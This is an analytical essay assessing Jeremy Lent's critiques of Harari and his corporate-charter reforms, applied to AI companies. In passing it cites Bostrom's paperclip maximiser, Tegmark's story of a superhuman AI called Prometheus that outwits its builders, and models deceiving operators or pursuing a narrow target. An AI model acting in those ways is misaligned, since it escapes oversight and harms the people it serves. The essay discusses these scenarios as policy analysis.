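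Research on small brains gives mixed support to the hope of uploading a person's mind to a computer. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the fruit fly's brain using little more than its wiring and the type of signal each neuron sends. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and control feeding. But Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one by one in a worm that has only 302, and found that the wiring often failed to predict how signals spread. Some chemical signals travel outside the mapped connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a faithful copy might need far more than a wiring diagram.

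Lent's evidence supports the view that brains are not computers, if a computer is a machine whose programs can be moved freely to another machine. It makes uploading a mind look much harder than the comparison with moving files suggests, but it does not show that uploading is impossible. It also does not show that AI cannot match creative human work, because a machine can produce the same result by a different process. Harari's prediction of capable machines therefore does not depend on his premise that organisms are algorithms, and both he and Lent are mistaken if they think it does.

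### Mathematics as a test of creative work

Mathematics offers a clear test because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who finds it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs grows as points are added. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

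In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. One consequence concerns the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

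Such work is hard to dismiss as a fast search through possibilities. When the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The models learned from human mathematics, as human mathematicians do.

These results are strong evidence against any suggestion in Lent's letter that creative work is safe because people are not machines. They fit better with his 2023 essay, in which he expects AI to surpass humans at conceptual reasoning. But mathematicians often say they rely on intuition and a sense of beauty. If those belong to animate intelligence, AI has now done some of mathematicians' work without them.

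A song or a novel is different, because part of its value may lie in the audience's belief that somebody felt what it expresses. A correct proof is also not evidence that its maker feels or is conscious of anything. Wisdom is harder to classify. Researchers could test an AI for it by examining its advice if wisdom means good judgement about what people need, but good advice would never be enough if wisdom must include felt concern, as Lent's account implies.

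### Liberalism, meaning and doing nothing

Lent accuses Harari of repeating Margaret Thatcher's slogan "There Is No Alternative", because Harari wrote that after communism collapsed only "the liberal story remained". But Harari was describing the 1990s. In *21 Lessons* he says that by 2018 the world had no convincing story left, and Lent himself quotes him saying that liberalism "has no obvious answers to the biggest problems we face". Harari wanted to open a debate about alternatives, which Thatcher's slogan ruled out.

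Lent's better complaint is that Harari ignored alternatives that already exist. He mentions the economist Kate Raworth and the Earth Charter, a statement of ethical principles that more than 6,000 organisations have endorsed. He blames corporate media for keeping such ideas from the public. That explanation is weak in Raworth's case, since Random House published her *Doughnut Economics* in 2017 and it became a bestseller. Harari could also reply that he uses "story" for a belief that organises the lives of hundreds of millions of people, and no successor to liberalism has done that yet. Still, he might have discussed the leading candidates, since he was looking for a new story.

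Lent's charge about meaning concerns Harari's reading of Buddhism. Harari, who meditates for two hours a day, summarises the Buddha's teaching as "Life has no meaning, and people don't need to create any meaning." When people ask what they should do, Harari's Buddha answers, "Do nothing. Absolutely nothing." Lent, who also meditates, worries that this excuses people who ignore ecological collapse. He points to the Buddhist principle that all things depend on each other, which inspired the peace activism of the monk Thích Nhất Hạnh, and to *metta*, a practice of compassion towards others.

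In context, Harari's advice to "do nothing" is about the mind. He explains that a person can sit motionless for hours while inventing stories and identities, and he wants people to stop inventing them. He also puts suffering at the centre of ethics, which gives people a reason to act, and Lent acknowledges that Harari drew attention to the cruelty of factory farming. Lent also objects that humans have an instinct to create meaning, but this shows that the habit is hard to break, not that people need it. Lent is right about the risk of a slogan, though, because many readers will remember "do nothing" and forget the explanation.

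### The future as a spectator sport

Lent's last charge is that Harari watches humanity as a detached observer and takes no responsibility for what he sees. Lent's main evidence is that Harari admits his own forecast "seems patently unjust" but excuses himself by saying "this is a historical prediction, not a political manifesto". Lent replies that an observer of society is part of it, so his conclusions change what happens and he has a duty to act on them.

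The quotation joins two separate points. In the passage from *Homo Deus*, "patently unjust" describes elites seeking eternal youth while billions live in poverty. The remark about a manifesto introduces the point that pursuing immortality may be a big mistake. Lent leaves out the clarification Harari calls the most important, which is that he offers the forecast mainly as "a way of discussing our present choices". Harari adds that if people choose differently and prove him wrong, so much the better.

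Harari himself makes Lent's point about observers when he notes that societies, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. He argues that Marx's prediction of revolution failed in Britain and France partly because capitalists read Marx and improved their workers' conditions. He also recounts how lawns began as a status symbol for European aristocrats, so that a couple planning a garden can see that they are free to want something else. This is very close to what Lent calls "cultural mindfulness", the practice of noticing inherited patterns of thought to change them.

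Other readers have nevertheless shared Lent's impression. Public Discourse notes that Harari says the war against death "seems to be inevitable" and then describes it as a matter for discussion. Publishers Weekly's review of *Homo Deus* says that he claims to offer possibilities but builds a case for one specific outcome. Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, goes further and reads Harari as a prophet of transhumanism who wants no moral limits on progress. That is a misreading, because Harari is warning of a big mistake in the passage Bentz relies on. Bentz also quotes a line from a 2017 edition in which Harari invites readers who dislike these futures to "think and behave in new ways".

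Harari's argument about predictions also implies that a forecast can encourage what it describes, though he does not pursue this. A parent who reads that the neighbours will soon enhance their children has a new reason to consider doing the same, and an investor may see a market. This is the part of Lent's charge that holds up, and a disclaimer does little to answer it.

Harari does not appear to have answered the letter in public. His later work makes it harder to see him as a spectator. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and in an essay that June, Lent called for governments to enact the same kind of measures. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari argues that AI is an agent, not merely a tool, because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. He wants governments to ban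 bots that pose as people, and he wants strong institutions, such as courts and a free press, that can detect and correct their own errors. He rejects the idea that technology determines the outcome.

Lent cannot take credit for this change of emphasis, because Harari had written in *21 Lessons*, months before the letter, that the ownership of data might be the most important political question of the era. *Nexus* answers the charge that Harari has nothing to recommend, but Lent could still object that rules for bots and data leave in place the economic system that determines what companies build.

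## AI, the corporation and what Lent would build instead

Lent had raised that objection about a year before he wrote to Harari. In November 2017 Stephen Hawking warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization. In an essay on the left-wing site ZNetwork, Lent replied that futurists were looking for the threat in the wrong place. He borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. Lent argued that people had already created something like this in the 17th century by inventing the corporation. It exists to maximise returns to investors, cannot go to prison, need never die, and has no interest of its own in human welfare.

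In 2017 Lent already accepted that the futurists had good reason to worry, but he used AI mainly as a comparison. He has since come to treat it as a danger in its own right.

### From comparison to alarm

In his June 2023 essay for Resilience, Lent called AI an existential risk and backed several proposals for controlling it. Developers would label AI-generated material and publish their source code. The law would presume each new model unsafe until its developer proved it safe, as it does with medicines. A UN panel would recommend further rules, and governments would restrict more powerful AI until someone solved the alignment problem of making an AI's goals compatible with human welfare.

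Governments have since taken up some of the milder ideas. The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since that September. But neither the United States nor the European Union makes developers prove a general-purpose model safe before they release it. Publishing source code conflicts with the aim of restricting AI, because it would help people copy a system without its safeguards.

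Lent argued that the alignment problem combines two questions: what people need to flourish, and how to make AI serve those needs. To answer the first, he drew on the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef's list of universal needs, which includes subsistence, affection, freedom and participation, and added a healthy biosphere. Separating the two questions is useful because an AI that does exactly what a customer asks can still harm the customer or someone else. But he goes too far in saying that alignment research will get nowhere without an account of wellbeing. Researchers can try to stop a model from deceiving its operators without first agreeing on what makes a good life.

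In July 2026 Lent said AI accelerates harms that capitalism already causes. Windigo's Law, his rule about capital's search for returns, is named after an Ojibwe story about a monster that grows hungrier the more it eats. The law applies to AI through funding, because an entrepreneur can build a system only if investors expect a profit, and a successful founder then has to make money from it before competitors do.

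Lent fears "digital feudalism", in which a few people own the AI systems and everyone else loses the power to bargain by withholding labour. As evidence that workers are already weak, he says over a third of the US workforce are gig workers. That figure comes from surveys that count anyone who did some freelance work during the year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2023 that 7.4% of workers were independent contractors in their main job. The lower figure doesn't undermine his point about bargaining, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

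He also expects AI to destroy people's shared sense of reality, because platforms earn more from material that inflames their users. He writes that false news reaches six times as many people as true news. But Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) found that true stories on Twitter took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They thought the main reason was that people like to share surprising news, so their study doesn't show that profit-seeking algorithms caused the difference.

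The philosopher Zak Stein uses the term "attachment hacking" for AI that exploits the human need to form bonds by imitating understanding and care. Lent repeats a claim that therapy and companionship are the most popular use of AI. But Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in a study with OpenAI, classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships or personal reflection. The problem can still be serious, because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

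In 2023 Lent compared AI to an invasion by hostile aliens that might unite humanity, and in 2026 he wrote that its threats might become catalysts for a fairer society. He announced two further essays, one on opportunities that AI may offer people working for change and one on what it would mean to develop AI in line with the flourishing of humans and other life. But a common threat doesn't always unite people, and Lent himself says that economic and geopolitical pressures are driving a worldwide race to deploy AI.

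### How far a corporation resembles a misaligned AI

Lent's comparison explains well how harm can happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose an investor puts $100 into a mining company. If the mine does well, the investor's gain has no limit. If it poisons a river and the company goes bankrupt, the investor loses $100 and the people downstream bear the rest of the loss. In Resilience's *Our Civilization’s Disease Has a Name* (2026), Lent adds that a company that puts its workers ahead of its returns will lose to rivals that don't. Competition therefore keeps rewarding the same behaviour, whoever is in charge. Researchers similarly worry that an AI system pursuing one measurable target may ignore everything the target leaves out.

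But a corporation consists of people, who can refuse orders, resign, strike or talk to a journalist, and it can't think much faster than they do. Governments can also regulate it, break it up or dissolve it. Lent writes that corporations emerge "unscathed" from major crimes in virtually all cases. Yet in November 2025 a US bankruptcy judge approved a plan to dissolve Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, and transfer its business to a new company with a public mission. The law did work, though it took eighteen years from the company's first guilty plea. Nobody knows whether the law would work on an AI more capable than its regulators.

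The comparison also hides a difference between the two dangers. Lent opens *An Excerpt from Ecocivilization*, from the chapter on industry in his 2026 book, with a story by the physicist Max Tegmark. A team of idealists builds a superhuman AI called Prometheus to end war and inequality, and Prometheus outwits them. The team already has the motives that Lent wants to give companies. A better corporate charter might have made them more cautious, but they would still have needed a way to control the machine.

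### Lent's legal history

Lent's argument for changing charters relies on the principle of shareholder primacy, which he says the US Supreme Court wrote into law in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Michigan's Supreme Court, not the US Supreme Court, decided that case. He also suggests that it was mainly about wages, but the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of Ford, sued because Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that he could expand production and cut the price of his cars. The judges ordered him to pay a dividend of about $19 million but let him go on expanding.

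In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and generations of law students have studied the case because of that sentence. But it does not bind courts in other states. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges usually defer to directors' business decisions. The US Supreme Court said in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Much of the pressure on managers to pursue profit comes from investors who can replace them and from pay that rises with the share price. Changing a company's charter to state a new purpose might therefore make little difference unless it also changed who holds power.

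Several of Lent's other examples need correcting. He writes that Chevron has paid none of a $9.5 billion judgment for pollution in Ecuador, but leaves out that a US federal court found in 2014 that the plaintiffs' lawyer had obtained the judgment by fraud. The warning about corporations that he attributes to Abraham Lincoln is almost certainly a forgery. His claim that 69 of the world's 100 largest economies are corporations comes from comparing companies' sales with governments' revenue, which is much smaller than a country's whole economy.

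His account of early charters is better supported, since they often had a limited purpose and an expiry date. The Second Bank of the United States received a twenty-year charter in 1816, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut lending to pressure the government, which hurt businesses across the country, but the charter still expired in 1836. Many states later replaced individual charters with general incorporation laws, partly to stop legislators from granting charters as favours. Lent describes corporations as breaking out of these controls, but reformers had good reasons to remove some of them.

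### Charters that expire

Lent would make every corporation above a certain size adopt a "triple bottom line" of people, planet and profit. Each company's charter would last five years, and the company would have to prove it had met all three standards to renew it. He expects companies to capture any ordinary regulator by offering its staff jobs, so he would have a panel decide on renewals. Its members could be chosen by sortition, or random selection, and would represent employees, customers and people living near the company's operations.

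A panel could renew a charter on condition that the company fix a problem by a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, the panel could impose an equity fine by giving some or all of the company's shares, with seats on the board, to the people it had harmed. The company would keep operating under different control, so the panel could punish even a company that was too big to close. The law professor John Coffee proposed a version of the equity fine in 1981, because a large cash fine can lead to layoffs.

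Lent says that equity fines have rarely if ever been tried, but one bankruptcy had a similar result. When the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville reorganised in 1988, a trust for people with asbestos-related diseases received half of its shares, and later held about four-fifths. The trust soon ran short of money and then paid most claimants a tenth or less of what their claims were worth. Shares also give victims a financial interest in the company's profits, which may be awkward if the profits come from whatever hurt them.

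Repeated fines would move a company towards what Lent calls the Future Guardian model. Its board represents investors, customers, employees, commercial partners, the community and the environment, each with one-sixth of the votes. Investors would have to win over three other groups to get a majority. This might not prevent misconduct, because workers and local politicians may want to protect a company's sales as much as its investors do. At Volkswagen, employees' representatives held half the seats on the supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the shareholder votes, when regulators discovered in 2015 that the company had been cheating on emissions tests.

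### An AI company applies for renewal

A hypothetical AI company called Halden has 100 million shares, runs data centres and sells a chatbot. In its fifth year, officials draw a panel by lot from its staff, its subscribers and people who live near its data centres. Halden is very profitable, but its gas turbines have polluted the air more than it said they would. Its own research also shows that a companionship feature makes some lonely teenagers more isolated. Managers kept the feature because it increased subscriptions.

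The panel renews the charter on condition that Halden replace the turbines and redesign the feature within two years. Halden replaces the turbines but leaves the feature almost unchanged. So the panel takes 20 million shares from existing investors and gives them to a trust for the affected teenagers, along with a fifth of the seats on the board. If Halden fails again, the next transfer could leave its investors without control.

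The panel would find the turbines easier to judge than the chatbot. Pollution is measurable, but many other users may have found the chatbot feature helpful, and "people" has no numerical target for Halden to meet. Much of the power would therefore belong to whoever wrote the standard. Lent's panel would also consist of people with a stake in the case, whom a court would remove from a jury. Halden's employees may fear for their jobs, and its subscribers may like the feature. The panel would need its own investigators, because Halden would know far more than the panel did.

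Five years is also a long time in AI. A company chartered when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would not come up for renewal until late 2027. A panel can punish a company for past harm, but punishment would not help after an irreversible disaster. Lent's 2023 proposal to make developers prove safety before release is more relevant to such risks.

### Mondragon and technology outside the market

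Lent's main evidence that a large enterprise can work differently is Mondragon, a group of worker-owned cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country that dates from 1956. He told Scientific American that it employs about 80,000 people and that its highest-paid chief executive earns at most six times as much as the lowest-paid worker. Mondragon now reports about 70,000 workers. It has survived for seven decades, which is evidence against the strict form of Lent's claim that competition eliminates companies that put workers first.

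Mondragon's household appliance maker, Fagor, went bankrupt in 2013 after the group's other cooperatives refused to lend it more money. The group found new jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's worker-owners, which few conventional companies would have done. But most employees of Mondragon's foreign subsidiaries are not members and have no vote, and two of its most successful cooperatives, Orona and Ulma, left in 2022 to gain more independence. Mondragon shows that workers can own a big business and share its income more equally, but it is weaker evidence that worker ownership reduces harm to outsiders, who also have no vote.

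Lent recommends keeping technology out of for-profit ownership from the start. In the Garrison Institute's *Ecological Civilization and the End of Extractive Capitalism* (2026), a podcast interview, he describes a version of Uber in which drivers control their own data, set their own terms and share the income. A driver with ten years of five-star ratings could take that record to a competing service, so no platform could retain drivers by withholding their ratings. He also likes fab labs, community workshops that share designs anyone can build from.

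The ratings idea could work through an ordinary law. Building advanced AI without corporate ownership is harder, because training a leading model costs far more than writing an encyclopedia with volunteers. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer, and published its training data. It is an alternative to corporate ownership, but it is much less capable than the best commercial systems.

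### Feasibility and backcasting

If only one country adopted Lent's charters, it would risk losing companies to others. His 2017 essay describes governments using weak laws to compete for corporations. Allen White, a specialist in corporate redesign, calls the conflict between global companies and national charters a "chartering mismatch", and argues in Common Dreams (2020) for transnational control of transnational corporations. Moving can be easy. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to reincorporate in Texas. A government could respond by applying the charter rules to every large company that sells in its market, as the European Union does with its AI Act, but this would work only if the market were too big for companies to abandon.

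Domestic politics is no easier. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a milder law, under which American companies with revenue above $1 billion would need a federal charter and employees would elect at least 40% of directors. Congress never voted on it. In a review of *Ecocivilization*, the Milwaukee weekly Shepherd Express called the book's utopianism inescapable and objected that a few malicious actors could block the plan at any stage.

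Lent proposes backcasting, a planning method that starts from a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In an essay quoted in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Ecocivilization*, he says most people judge what is "realistic" by what improvements are possible now, whereas he judges it by what civilization would need in order to last. He considers it unrealistic to expect small reforms to prevent collapse.

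This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the present system can continue. It can also change what people do today. Someone who wants every large company to have an expiring charter might begin by attaching one to government contracts or subsidies, an option that a reformer looking only for the easiest next step might never consider. But a reform can be necessary without anyone being able to pass it. Lent treats charter reform as one of four cornerstones, together with a universal social dividend, citizens' assemblies and legal rights for nature. He makes the problem harder by saying that none can succeed in isolation, because someone still has to win the first one without the others.

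Lent expects crises to help, because people can rebuild a system more easily once it has begun to break down. Meanwhile, in Resilience's *Finding a lever for civilizational transformation* (2026), he urges people to build and connect cooperatives and other groups that already follow different principles, though he admits that outside pressure sometimes threatens their survival. White, writing for the Great Transition Initiative, calls it a "high-stakes gamble" to wait for an epochal shift before taking interim steps towards redesigning corporations. In Resilience's *An exchange on Jeremy Lent’s essay 'Toward an Ecocivilization'* (2026), Michael Lewis argues that people came to trust in institutional reform during two centuries of abundant fossil energy and a stable climate, and should reconsider their priorities now that those conditions are ending. If he is right, the future from which Lent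 works backwards may no longer be possible.

### Anthropic and OpenAI as a limited test

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company already have something like a triple bottom line. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But the companies chose this status, their charters don't expire, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they usually need at least 2% of the shares to do so. Lent's charters would be compulsory for all large corporations, and outsiders would judge compliance.

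Anthropic also created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Windigo's Law would predict this decision, but so would a sincere belief in the argument, and we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

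Lent told the Garrison Institute that OpenAI's success had "demolished" its safeguards. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise billions of dollars for computing, and capped investors' returns until 2025. "Demolished" is too strong, since the nonprofit still appoints the company's board. But when the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of whom owned stakes in the company. The board agreed within five days to take him back. Lent's renewal panels could face similar pressure, because employees would sit on them.

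Both companies were competing with others that had no such duties, and Musk's xAI gave up its public benefit status in 2024. Compulsory charters would put every large American developer under the same obligations, so none could claim that a domestic rival with a looser charter had forced its decisions, though they could still make that claim about a rival in China.
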